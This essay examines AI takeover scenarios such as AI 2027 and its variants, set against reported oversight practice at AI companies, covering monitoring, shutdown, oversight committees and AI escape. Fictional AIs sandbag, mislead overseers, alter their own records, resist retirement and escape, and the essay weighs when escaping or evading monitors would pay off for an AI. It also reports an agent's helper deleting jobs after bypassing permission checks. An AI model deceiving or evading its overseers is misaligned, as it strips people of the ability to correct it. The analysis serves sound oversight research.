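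Alex Palcuie, who helps keep Anthropic's public service running, says in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a conference talk published in August 2026, that Claude does not run the on-call rotation and that his team is still hiring. He thinks that could change. For now, he finds Claude superhuman at gathering evidence. On New Year's Eve, he asked it about a rise in server errors. It noticed that about 200 accounts were each sending exactly 22 images, found about 4,000 similar accounts created in the same period, and concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie would have treated the errors as a software bug and not alerted the team that deals with abuse.

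Claude is much worse at working out causes. Anthropic's servers store partial results to avoid processing the same text again. When they lose that store, the extra processing makes requests and errors rise together. Claude repeatedly blamed a surge in demand and recommended more servers, and Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. If Claude had been able to act without him, Anthropic might have paid for more servers and left the fault in place.

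The two accounts are fairly consistent. Claude has more freedom where mistakes do less harm. A mistake in the testing system mostly delays Anthropic's engineers, while one in the public service affects customers. Anthropic similarly says that an agent that can only read a database can be used much more widely than one that can change a live system.

Anthropic gives its incident-response agent and its automated code reviewer separate, single-purpose accounts with only the permissions they need. Access to model weights requires two-party approval, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the company's latest risk assessment. By January 2027, Anthropic wants a system that investigates attacks with "minimal or no human involvement", beginning with possible cyberattacks on some of its product surfaces. This target concerns misuse of the company's products.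 By the same date, Anthropic also wants AI to analyze records of all its critical development work for signs of trouble from staff, outsiders or other AI systems. That would bring AI closer to the job Agent-4 has at OpenBrain, although reading records doesn't require the power to change anything.

| Work at Anthropic | What Claude does | Who has the authority |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in the testing system | Sorts alerts, investigates, proposes fixes | Claude decides whether to wake an engineer; engineers approve most fixes |
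| One team's feature releases | Raises or lowers a feature's share of traffic | The agent, using an engineer's permissions |
| Failures in the public service | Gathers evidence and suggests causes | Engineers |
| Changes to the code base | Writes most changes and reviews them | A named person owns each change, which needs approval |
| Access to model weights | No role described | Two parties must approve |
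| Dividing chips among teams, granting access rights | No role described | Not described |

The last row matters most for a handover, and none of these accounts covers it. They also come almost entirely from Anthropic, so they don't show what OpenAI, Google or Meta allow their models to do. In April 2025, Stix and colleagues described a significant information gap about how AI companies use their models internally. They found no public evidence either way on whether companies apply their internal models with minimal scrutiny. Anthropic has since published much more, but mainly about the work its models do rather than what they could do without permission.

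An AI can also end up with more authority than anyone meant to give it. According to rud.is, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, some of the agent's helpers ran without the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the helper meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake. A list of the powers that managers had knowingly granted would not have included the power to delete the others. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the bypass.

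### Whether companies will hold back

In *AI as Normal Technology*, computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect people and organizations to remain mostly in charge as AI spreads, and a growing share of people's jobs to consist of controlling AI. They call this their median outcome and don't put a probability on it. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant.

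Their argument depends on separating stages that people often treat as one. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, distinguishes the invention of a new capability, its development into useful products, and the spread of those products as people adapt to them. He sees a big gap between models and products, and warns that testing a model doesn't show whether a product built on it is useful. A model that beats every human at hacking is an invention, which becomes a product when it is built into a security system that engineers can configure, audit and reverse. A company also has to change its staffing and rules before it can rely on that system. On this view, OpenBrain's move from a new model to a new head of security within a few weeks skips most of the process.

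Palcuie says in his talk that if any company had AI running on-call duty, it would be the one that makes the model, and his company doesn't. Anthropic has found that the longest uninterrupted Claude Code runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. Because the increase was smooth across model releases, the company suspects that its models could already work with more autonomy than people give them. Trust does seem to lag behind ability, but it is growing quickly. If the longest runs kept doubling every three months, they would last a full day after another 15 months.

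One reply is that competition will wear this caution down. In *AI 2027*, people who refuse to use Agent-5 lose out to rivals who rely on it. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an online response to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI normal. It also warns against slowing defensive work while adversaries speed up attacks. Stix and colleagues say that companies may keep their best models to themselves for competitive reasons. Much of what slows adoption elsewhere, such as cautious customers, would then be missing. Anthropic likewise acknowledges, in discussing pauses, that whoever continues while others stop could inherit the lead.

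This reply assumes that companies that delegate more do better, which isn't always true. Suppose that letting AI change the cluster without approval makes research 5% faster but causes two extra three-day outages each quarter. The company gains about four and a half days and loses six. A sensible competitor would keep requiring approval, and Claude's trouble with causes suggests that many companies are still in this position. If better models cut the extra outages to one a quarter, the company would gain more time than it lost, even if nobody's attitude to risk had changed.

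Competition therefore discourages delegation only while the AI makes harmful mistakes that managers can see. It does not discourage a company from trusting a misaligned AI that runs the cluster well, and in *AI 2027*, Agent-4 runs OpenBrain well. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about most organizations but wrong about the few companies that build the most capable models, and a scenario like *AI 2027* requires only one of those companies to delegate.

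A slow handover may also be hard to reverse. Palcuie worries that if AI handles routine failures, junior engineers won't learn from them and senior engineers will lose some of their skill. His team could still run the service without Claude today. A team that had let AI handle its failures for several years might have the authority to take the work back but too few people who knew how to do it.

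## What the scenarios assume about human oversight

A developer that hands work to an AI can still monitor it and keep the power to stop it. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, the fictional developer OpenBrain has four layers of oversight by October 2027. Older AI models monitor the newest one, and staff read the monitors' reports. Officials and the company have agreed on an emergency shutdown system for the data centers, and a committee of executives and officials decides whether OpenBrain may keep using its best model. In one of the story's two endings, people lose control with all four layers in place.

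### Older models as monitors

In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain uses Agent-2 to help supervise Agent-3 in April 2027, because Agent-3 produces far more text than people can read. Agent-2 would notice something blatant, such as code that clearly prepares for an escape. It can also catch some problems in work it doesn't understand. In one check, Agent-2 asks Agent-3 to run an experiment, wipes Agent-3's memory, and requests the same experiment with a different explanation of its purpose. If the results differ, Agent-2 tells a person, even though it could not have done the calculation itself, but the check misses a false result that Agent-3 gives both times.

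By September, copies of Agent-3 read every line of code in the company. Agent-4 also does a great deal of thinking that never becomes code, and a footnote estimates how much of its total activity OpenBrain could check. The estimate assumes that OpenBrain uses 1% of its computing power for monitoring, and that the monitor is a smaller model that needs a tenth as much computing power per step as Agent-4. If Agent-4 uses nearly all of OpenBrain's computing power, the monitor can check 10% of its steps, leaving 90% unchecked.

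The result depends on that last condition, which isn't in the footnote. OpenBrain used only 6% of its computing power to run Agent-3 in June. If Agent-4 had the same share, checking everything it did would take 0.6% of OpenBrain's computing power, which is within the 1% budget. The table shows how much of Agent-4's activity that budget would cover under different assumptions.

| Share of computing power that runs Agent-4 | Monitor costs a tenth as much as Agent-4 | Monitor costs as much as Agent-4 |
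|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 1% |
| 25% | 40% | 4% |
| 6% | All of it | 17% |

A monitor that checks a random 10% of Agent-4's steps could still catch something Agent-4 does often. If Agent-4 misbehaves 22 times, the monitor has about a 90% chance of seeing at least one case. But if it recognizes only one in twenty of the cases it sees, its chance of catching Agent-4 falls to about 10%, and Agent-4 would have to misbehave some 460 times before that chance reached 90%.

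OpenBrain could monitor more of its AI systems' activity by using more computing power for it. In Steven Veld's 2026 variant of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses 3% of its computing power for all safety work, while its rival NeuroMorph raises its share from 4% to 9% after a software update by one of its models kills four hospital patients. Building a monitor that understands Agent-4 is harder, because any model that capable would need monitoring too.

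Monitoring gets worse in the ending where OpenBrain keeps racing. Agent-5 is cheaper and faster to run than Agent-3 or Agent-4, so managers find it hard to justify paying more for those less capable models. Agent-2 therefore does most of the monitoring, although it is three generations behind Agent-5, and Agent-5 has designed much of the monitoring system.

In *AI 2027*, the monitors catch Agent-4 in September. Agent-3's tests suggest that Agent-4 is holding back on alignment research. Probes, which are tools that look for particular topics in a model's internal activity, detect it thinking about deception and AI takeover during unrelated work. *AI 2027* suggests that a real developer might well catch nothing, so the scenario is fairly optimistic about monitoring here. The monitors can't provide proof, however. OpenBrain already had AI lie detectors, but they raised so many false alarms that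 staff ignored them. A probe that wrongly flags one passage in a thousand raises 1,000 false alarms per million passages, and OpenBrain has about ten alignment researchers to investigate them.

### What staff can judge

The company's researchers can train Agent-3 to be honest only where they can tell an honest answer from a dishonest one. It passes their honesty tests on well-defined machine learning tasks, but on vaguer questions they end up rewarding answers that seem honest. When they correct bad behavior, they can't tell whether they have removed the cause or only the symptom. Agent-3's behavior is consistent with having adopted the company's rules, but also with biding its time.

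Reading the model's reasoning could help to settle this, but OpenBrain gives that up in March 2027. Until then, its models think in written English. Agent-3 instead thinks in what the scenario calls neuralese, long lists of numbers that pass directly from one step of thinking to the next. Neuralese could carry more than 1,000 times as much information per step as a word or part of a word, which carries about 17 bits. The change makes the model more capable, but people can't read neuralese. By September, Agent-3 can't read Agent-4's neuralese either.

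When staff ask Agent-4 to explain its research, it pretends that the work is too complicated and gives needlessly confusing answers. Some of the work really is too complicated, so the excuse is hard to refute. The alignment team writes more urgent memos, which the company ignores as it did the earlier ones.

AI 2027 acknowledges that much of this depends on neuralese. It says that, as of April 2025, no leading company was known to use neuralese in its best models. If the first models to automate AI research still think in mostly honest English, it says, misalignment would be much easier to notice and the story would be more optimistic. It also mentions an intermediate possibility, in which models think in artificial languages that are efficient but hard for people to follow.

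Real models may be becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI has reported this about the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it began to release in September 2026. The report is credible because a company has little reason to invent such a problem, though outsiders can't easily measure how large the problem is. A developer could evidently lose some of its ability to read a model's reasoning without deciding to.

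### The shutdown system

In *AI 2027*, US intelligence agencies worry in August 2027 that a rogue AI might escape and ally with a foreign power. Nobody knows how to prevent that, but officials and OpenBrain agree on an emergency system to shut down any data center where they detect something suspicious. The scenario describes the system in one sentence, and nobody in the story uses it.

In AI 2027, the agreed standard of "anything suspicious" probably should have led someone to shut down the data center the next month. Probes were raising alarms, tests pointed to sabotage, and alignment researchers had made the case in a memo, but OpenBrain's leaders held a series of tense meetings instead. The standard may be too broad to act on, since a company that shut down a data center for every false alarm would get little work done. Managers will then require stronger evidence, and they are likely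 to decide how much under pressure from the AI race. They would have less room to do so if the agreement had specified what evidence was enough and who had to act on it.

Detection is also a problem because, from September, Agent-4 monitors the network for suspicious traffic, so the people who could shut it down rely partly on its monitoring to know when they should. Even so, people could probably still switch Agent-5 off in December. On that account, the shutdown mechanism works for at least three months after the first good reason to use it, and the failure is people's decision not to.

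### The committee's vote

The decision goes to the Oversight Committee, which the government sets up in October after a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but drops the idea after employees protest. Company leaders sit on the committee alongside government officials. Worried researchers ask it to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise of more safety training and better monitoring, with research continuing at almost full speed.

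In both endings of AI 2027, the committee votes 6 to 4. In the racing ending it votes to keep using Agent-4, and in the other it votes to slow down and reassess. Either result would reverse if two members changed their votes. The authors didn't mean the close votes to imply that the two endings are equally likely. They wrote the racing ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them, and then looked for the most likely way that people could stay in control from the same point. They prefer the decision to slow down, but they don't recommend the rest of that ending as a plan.

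After the vote to continue, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes that cause the warning signs to disappear, and the committee loses its best reason to reconsider. Agent-5 later works out what evidence would make the committee stop, and makes sure that none appears. The leaders get another chance to stop in November, when China offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders tell the President there is no reason to stop when they are winning, and he agrees.

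In their April 2025 report on internal deployment, Stix and colleagues recommend combining several imperfect protections, so that one catches what another misses. They propose a board to oversee how a company uses its own models, a team to enforce the rules, and emergency plans drawn up with governments. If each of four layers missed a dangerous AI one time in five, and their failures were unrelated, all four would miss it once in 625 times. But OpenBrain's layers are closely related, because the committee depends on what staff tell it and staff depend on the monitors. If whatever defeats one layer defeats them all, the chance of failure is one in five.

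An outside check might have depended less on the others, but OpenBrain's definition of deployment prevented one. The company had promised to share models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it counted only release outside the company as deployment, so the institute never got early access to the models OpenBrain kept for itself. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 laws and proposals in the US and the European Union and found that most could be read to also cover internal use.

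### How the slowdown ending recovers

After the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain locks the memory bank that Agent-4's copies share before shutting Agent-4 down. Half a million copies that had been exchanging thoughts directly now have to write to one another in English on Slack, the office messaging service. Weaker models can read all of these messages, and they help the alignment team find enough lies to train a better lie detector.

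OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside researchers, making its alignment team about five times as large. The team takes stored versions of Agent-4 from one week earlier, two weeks earlier and so on, isolates them, and asks each the same questions about its past research. All of them claim the work is too complicated to explain, but because they can't communicate to agree on the details, they contradict one another under further questioning. The researchers conclude that Agent-4 had mostly learned how AI models work inside and had hidden this to build a successor that served its own goals. OpenBrain then shuts down Agent-4 and restarts older models such as Agent-3.

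Next it trains Safer-1, which builds on Agent-2's early training and thinks in English. Safer-1 makes research 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. It is still misaligned, but people can read its reasoning and would notice any substantial plot.

OpenBrain could recover partly because its staff could still lock the shared memory, even though Agent-4 ran the company's security. They had also kept earlier versions of Agent-4 and older models that could do useful research, and nobody had tampered with them. A real developer could prepare all this in advance, and storing old models costs very little compared with running a data center.

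The government also helps OpenBrain make up for the loss of Agent-4. In November, as DeepCent is catching up, the President tries to protect OpenBrain's lead by shutting down the projects of five American rivals and selling OpenBrain most of their computing power. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. OpenBrain still loses its lead by December, but the extra computing power helps it slowly pull ahead again by February 2028. A developer without such help would have had a stronger reason to keep using Agent-4.

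The recovery also depends on Agent-4's cooperation. Kokotajlo has since called it a flaw in this ending that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when people decide to shut it down. He thinks it would more likely resist, perhaps by escaping. OpenBrain even uses Agent-4 to help train Safer-1, because people can no longer keep up with the research alone. If Agent-4 resisted, it could interfere with almost every step, and the story would need another explanation for the recovery.

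The slowdown ending of AI 2027 restores human oversight only briefly. By April 2028, OpenBrain has Safer-4, which is far more intelligent than any person, and the alignment researchers can't keep up with it. AI systems have written most of the tests and most of the argument that it is safe. Safer-4 turns out to be aligned, but if it weren't, the staff would find out too late. Everything afterward depends on how well they improved the AI's training during the few months when people could read its reasoning.

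### Two AIs examine each other

In the AI Futures Project's 2026 variant, Agent-4 does resist, and people have Elara-3 to examine it instead of Agent-3. Agent-3 belonged to Agent-4's company and was much less capable, while Elara-3 comes from a rival, Elaris Labs, and is closer to Agent-4's level. The President orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to examine each other under the supervision of the Department of Energy, which can already obtain the weights of leading models under a law that Congress passed after the hospital deaths.

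Both companies have to hand over their model's complete memory and records. The department runs copies of each model in isolation so that they can't coordinate. In one week, the two AIs carry out hundreds of tests that would have taken human researchers months to design. They decode each other's memories, set each other realistic tasks, and examine each other's internals for signs of deliberate deception.

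Elara-3 becomes increasingly sure that Agent-4 is misaligned, and it is right. Agent-4, which has already altered its own records, responds by drawing attention to Elara-3's most suspicious behavior. Human scientists find the results ambiguous. When two AIs accuse each other, people can infer that at least one is wrong or lying, but not which one. To find out, they would need evidence they could check without trusting either model. Agent-4's original records might have provided some, if the company had stored a copy that Agent-4 couldn't reach.

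Veld thinks an honest AI has an advantage in such a contest because a false account eventually develops gaps. That would favor Elara-3 in a longer examination. But Elara-3 is honest partly because Veld is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. If both models had been misaligned, each might have had reasons to cover for the other, as Agent-4 and Deep-1 do in China.

The President stops Agent-4 because it is "more likely than not to be misaligned". In the original slowdown ending, OpenBrain's leaders wait for much stronger evidence, and the authors remark that what the leaders finally get would be far more than most people needed. How much evidence a leader should require depends on how bad each mistake would be. If running a misaligned Agent-4 would be 20 times as bad as shutting down a harmless one, the leader should stop it once the chance of misalignment exceeds about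 5%, even on inconclusive evidence. If the two mistakes would be equally bad, because a mistaken shutdown would let China win the race, the threshold rises to 50%. The committee's disagreement is therefore partly about Agent-4 and partly about how bad it would be to fall behind.

The government's report also undermines the compromise OpenBrain's chief executive proposes in the original story. It concludes that a misaligned model this capable could probably protect its goals from further safety training. A developer would have to build a new model by different methods, which takes much longer than another round of training.

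### Whether leaders race on

In both stories, companies keep going for fear of losing the race until the government steps in. Some events in 2026 contradict this. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in August in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI also held its largest planned training run until August 28. In September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a security incident. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* (2026), it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of those models on October 1. Reports date the incident to either September 2 or September 20, so the pause lasted four weeks at most and perhaps much less.

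Reuters reported in late September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests. Anthropic reported in August that it had stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

Of these, OpenAI's September pause comes closest to what OpenBrain's safety team asks for, because it covered use inside the company. Shelving a public release is weaker evidence, because OpenBrain also keeps Agent-2, Agent-3 and Agent-4 from the public while using them for its own research.

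The pauses also put less of a company's lead at risk than the choice in *AI 2027* does. A two-week pause would use up about a quarter of a two-month lead, and less if rivals paused too, as OpenAI and Anthropic did at around the same time. In the scenario, OpenBrain's safety team wants the company to give up its best model and design a less capable one, which could use up the entire lead. OpenAI and Anthropic were also responding to incidents that everyone could see, while OpenBrain has only circumstantial evidence. The events of 2026 therefore show that leading companies will stop for a few weeks after something goes visibly wrong, but not whether they would stop for months over a suspicion.

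OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company barred internet access during training and had teams of AI agents look for ways out of their restricted environments, then fixed the flaws they found. This is a sensible test, but it depends on the agents reporting every flaw, as OpenBrain assumes Agent-4 does. In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including its monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but as of October the two groups had not verified this.

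In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. OpenBrain's executives make much the same argument about DeepCent. Yet six months later, Anthropic did pause some of its training under this weaker policy.

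In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. OpenBrain has no such evaluators in 2027. Outsiders test only the small public version of Agent-3, a week before its release, and the public learns about Agent-4 from a leak. Evaluators inside the company could have seen the September 2027 warnings directly. METR's 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal records suggest that such access can be useful, but that a company may still withhold the most informative evidence from the public.

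### The White House accord

The US government's main response has been the accord that President Trump and six companies signed on September 29. According to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*, each company is to have internal controls on its models during training and deployment, a team that checks whether the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors to oversee the auditors' reports. The accord has no legal force or penalties, and no government agency supervises it. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that Trump called the approach "self-policing". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported the next day that the White House was considering making the accord binding.

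Compared with OpenBrain's arrangements, the accord adds a regular outside auditor but has no government officials on the committee. It has no equivalent of the emergency shutdown system, and it gives nobody outside the company the power to stop a model. The accord does cover training, which is an advantage over the voluntary checks that Trump ordered in June. Those checks apply before public release, so a company that kept a model like Agent-4 to itself would never reach them.

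The companies met the administration's AI task force on December 3 to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed to form the internal team and hire the outside auditor by the end of the year. By then they are also to announce how they will keep models from accessing systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date. A separate government report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due around then.

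The dates make the accord easier to judge because outsiders can see whether each company has hired an auditor. Knowing what the auditor may test would tell them more, but the accord leaves that open. It also doesn't specify which findings would require a company to stop using a model, the question that divided OpenBrain's committee.

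## Staying in the data center or escaping from it

A misaligned AI that runs its developer's computers could stay there and wait, or it could copy itself to machines the developer doesn't control. Scenario writers disagree about which it would do. The two cases need different defenses, because barriers around the model weights do little against an AI that doesn't try to leave.

### Why Agent-4 stays

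In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, Agent-4 is misaligned in September 2027 but doesn't try to escape, because OpenBrain will keep giving it responsibility and let it design Agent-5 as long as it seems loyal. Agent-4 plans to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4. A footnote says that the AI often breaks out in earlier takeover stories. *AI 2027* treats this as possible but not the most likely course, because people would eventually notice, and that drawback would probably outweigh the benefits.

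By escaping, Agent-4 would also lose most of its hardware. Training a model of its kind takes a large part of OpenBrain's cluster for about three weeks, so escaped copies would need similar computing power elsewhere to build a successor. Escaping might be slow, too. After Agent-2 was stolen, OpenBrain closed so many outside connections that thieves would need more than three months to copy Agent-3 the same way, and Agent-5 arrives only two months after Agent-4. Agent-4 might get out faster than thieves could, though, since it runs the network's security.

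Individual copies of Agent-4 don't mind being shut down, because that happens constantly in ordinary research. They protect the group as a whole. Switching off some copies therefore gives the rest no reason to escape, but a plan to retire the entire model might give them one.

The footnote also gives three reasons why this forecast could be wrong. One is that Agent-4 might fail to make Agent-5 share its goals. It starts out understanding how AI goals work no better than the human researchers do, and most of the benefit of staying depends on solving that problem. This seems the most serious of the three, but leaving wouldn't solve the problem either. OpenBrain could still build a stronger model without Agent-4's help, and the escaped copies would have to compete with that model using far fewer chips.

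Another is that a detected escape might do Agent-4 little harm. OpenBrain is in a hurry to beat China, so it might retrain the copies still in its data centers with hasty methods that don't work, and carry on. OpenBrain does something similar in the ending where it races on. But the committee that allowed this had only circumstantial evidence and was closely divided, so proof of an escape might well have changed its decision.

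Copies outside the data center could also act faster and more aggressively, since they would no longer need human approval. How much an AI would gain from this depends on how closely people supervise it inside. Agent-4 would gain little, because it already runs security and much of OpenBrain's daily work, and people review that work only afterward, if at all. An AI would gain much more at a company whose engineers approved every change. Strict oversight could thus make escape more attractive to a misaligned AI, so a developer that tightens its oversight should also protect its weights better.

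Agent-4's calculation can also change suddenly. Suppose it has a 60% chance of getting what it wants by staying and a 20% chance by escaping. If it learns that OpenBrain is about to retire it, its chance by staying might fall to 5%, making escape the better option even though it is no easier. A developer that has decided to retire a suspect model should therefore act quickly. In *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending, OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running for a while after the vote. Agent-4 could also do both. In Steven Veld's variant, it stays but lets spies steal a copy.

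### Stories in which the AI gets out

In Alvin Ånestrand's *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025), Agent-4 leaves for this reason. Ånestrand, who blogs about AI forecasting, follows *AI 2027* until mid-2026 and then adds rogue AIs, which copy themselves from machine to machine without human control. The first wave begins about six months after a model first gains this ability, when a developer publishes the weights of a similarly capable model. Some people run it carelessly, and others release it on purpose.

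By November 2026, roughly 100,000 copies are at large in this story. About 70% only try to earn money, 20% fight cyberwars for governments, 7% have miscellaneous goals, and 3%, or about 3,000, try to do harm. The total reaches a million in early 2027, after Agent-2 leaks, and 1.7 million by mid-2027. Governments can't remove them all without shutting down most data centers, so they target the most harmful ones.

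These rogue AIs do a lot of damage but don't take over. They lack the computing power to improve themselves much, so they remain well behind the models inside the leading companies. Ånestrand's story supports *AI 2027*'s case for staying in the data center, since even a million copies on scattered machines can't do the research that one large cluster makes possible.

Agent-4 escapes in October 2027, after it discovers that OpenBrain plans to replace it with a safer model, and begins to develop Agent-5 outside. The escape frightens the US and China into real cooperation. They build Consensus-1, which is aligned in this version, and introduce secure hardware that keeps rogue AIs off the world's chips. Agent-5 has fewer resources, and each side could destroy the other, so it accepts a settlement that gives it territory in space. Ånestrand thinks constant trouble from rogue AIs would keep governments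 willing to cooperate. That seems plausible, but his scenario also requires governments to align a superintelligence and secure the world's chips within a few months, which is much harder to believe.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are more pessimistic about escape in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book's scenario, a company called Galvanic trains an AI named Sable and keeps going despite warning signs. Sable escapes and expands in the outside world before it becomes superintelligent. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* points out that the book presents this as only one example of how a disaster might happen.

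On the book's website, *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* says the story deliberately shows an especially slow and comprehensible version. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and Sable might then have become superintelligent without the long middle part. Another page, *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, places the point of no return at Galvanic's decision to continue, because "it's too late" once a superhumanly smart AI with alien preferences has escaped.

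In the book, Sable has long-term memory and works as one unified mind. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a retelling in which Sable is closer to today's models, with many separate copies that reason in text. This change was meant to show that a dangerous escape might not require a major breakthrough. However, an AI that reasons in text would be easier to catch before it escaped, if someone was reading its reasoning.

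Governments recover from Agent-4's escape in Ånestrand's story, but nobody recovers from Sable's in Yudkowsky and Soares's. Much of the difference comes from what other AIs exist. Sable has no equal, which Yudkowsky and Soares defend as partly realistic, whereas the US and China can build a rival to Ånestrand's Agent-5. The governments in his story also know about the escape and have had more than a year of practice against weaker rogue AIs.

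Whether people notice an escape matters in other stories too. In Clymer's story, nobody notices that copies of U3 have escaped, and they cooperate with the U3 still inside the company. The company's own cluster still does most of the work of improving U3, so U3 has the advantages of both staying and leaving. In the short story *It Looks Like You're Trying to Take Over the World*, an AI called Clippy also escapes unnoticed, gathers enough outside computing power to train a stronger version of itself, and wins within a month.

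In *Scale Was All We Needed, At First*, DeepMind announces that its best AI has escaped, and the US government sets up a defense program within about a week. In Samuel Hammond's "AI and Leviathan", weak AIs leak onto the internet and countries rush to nationalize computing and telecommunications. The scenarios don't prove that detecting an escape saves people, because the AIs that escape unnoticed in them are also among the most capable. Clippy's success also depends on scattered machines being able to train a powerful model, and Ånestrand assumes they can't.

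### What the AI still needs from people

Control of a data center gives an AI computing power, the company's records and the best chance to shape the next model, but the AI still depends on people for electricity, spare parts, new chips and protection from attack. OpenBrain's late-2025 cluster needs about as much electricity as two large nuclear reactors produce. In August 2027 of the scenario, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, still makes more than 80% of the AI chips that America uses. If, for illustration, 5% of the 2.5 million chips in the 2025 cluster failed each year, technicians would have to replace about 340 a day.

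A large data center is also easy to find and can't move. In *AI 2027*, the White House asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack China's data centers as a last resort. An AI spread over thousands of rented machines would be a much harder target.

Without electricity, a data center stops within hours or days, depending on its backup supply. Without spare parts it would probably decline over months or years, and without new chips it would keep working but fall behind its rivals. Cutting the power is therefore the quickest of these ways to stop an AI, and in December 2027 people could probably still do this to Agent-5. According to a footnote, Agent-5 avoids risks because people still lead in physical capabilities and have nuclear weapons. It cares far more about reliability than speed, since a few years' delay would reduce what it could eventually gain in space by only a tiny fraction.

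Meanwhile, Agent-5 makes people unwilling to stop it. Almost everyone with access talks to it for hours a day, and senior officials feel they couldn't work without it. It then convinces the American military that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons, while China's AIs make the same argument in Beijing about the United States. Both countries create special economic zones, where AI plans the economy and governments waive most regulations. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and very high pay draws people who have lost their jobs to AI to build the factories.

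These workers help to build the robots that will replace them. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month, and by the scenario's estimate their economy would double in about a year on its own and faster with outside trade. If robot production then doubled every year, the zones would make about 32 million more robots by mid-2030, when the AI kills nearly everyone. If it doubled every six months, they would make about 61 million. Both figures are below 2% of the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers. However, robots can work day and night, and the AI would need to run only its own power stations, mines and factories. It is far from clear whether 61 million robots could do that, and the timetable for the takeover depends on it.

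An AI that escapes needs the same things but has no official position from which to ask for them. This is partly why the officials in *AI 2027* worry much more about a rogue AI allying with a foreign power than about what it could do alone. *AI 2027* compares such an AI to Cortés, who escaped from Tenochtitlan, allied with rival cities and returned with mostly native armies to destroy the city. A foreign government could give an escaped AI electricity, chips and protection. The AI would then be back in a data center, and its new host would have reasons to trust it no more than the old one did.

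### If the defenders improve too

Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) makes the strongest challenge to this account of how an AI outgrows its need for people. Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defenses stay roughly where they are. He argues that a world that can cure cancer and aging by 2029, as the scenario's does, should be able to protect itself much better than today's. He expects slower progress himself, but he doesn't dispute the scenario's dates or its claim that the AI is misaligned.

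His main example is disease, since the AI in the racing ending kills most people with biological weapons. He estimates that cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of airborne infections 4-fold, telling people immediately when they are infected could cut it 3-fold, and stronger immune defenses could cut it 1.5-fold, for a combined 18-fold reduction. A disease that each patient would otherwise pass to 15 others would then spread to fewer than one on average, and the outbreak would die out. Other measures could detect an unknown disease before it had spread far.

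Buterin accepts that an attack would still be extremely dangerous, but he thinks a high chance of even partial failure would discourage an AI that already holds a powerful position. This argument applies more to an AI that stayed in the data center than to one that escaped, because the AI that stayed has more to lose. Consensus-1 attacks only once it is almost certain to win, so better defenses would at least make it wait longer.

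Buterin makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. If everyone had good tools for finding software flaws, developers could fix most flaws before releasing a program. People could also have their own loyal AI systems that warn them about manipulation. But somebody has to install these defenses, and many hospitals and small utilities have trouble keeping up with today's security practices. Buterin says defense can succeed only if local authorities run physical security independently of the leading AI, and if that AI can't hack everyone's defenses at once and doesn't control what people read and hear.

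Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, doubts that anyone would be left to build such defenses. He imagines the leading companies absorbing or crushing their competitors in 2028, so that nearly all new technology comes from AIs with the wrong goals. These AIs could support plenty of defensive projects but leave out the ones that would stop them. Abram Demski, another participant in the discussion, makes a similar point and adds that the AIs might deliberately build poor versions of those defenses.

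Kokotajlo would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the front and at least one of them had an aligned AI. He expects aligning a model to set a company back by more than three months. In its February 2026 grading, his team judged that the real American leaders were within three months of each other.

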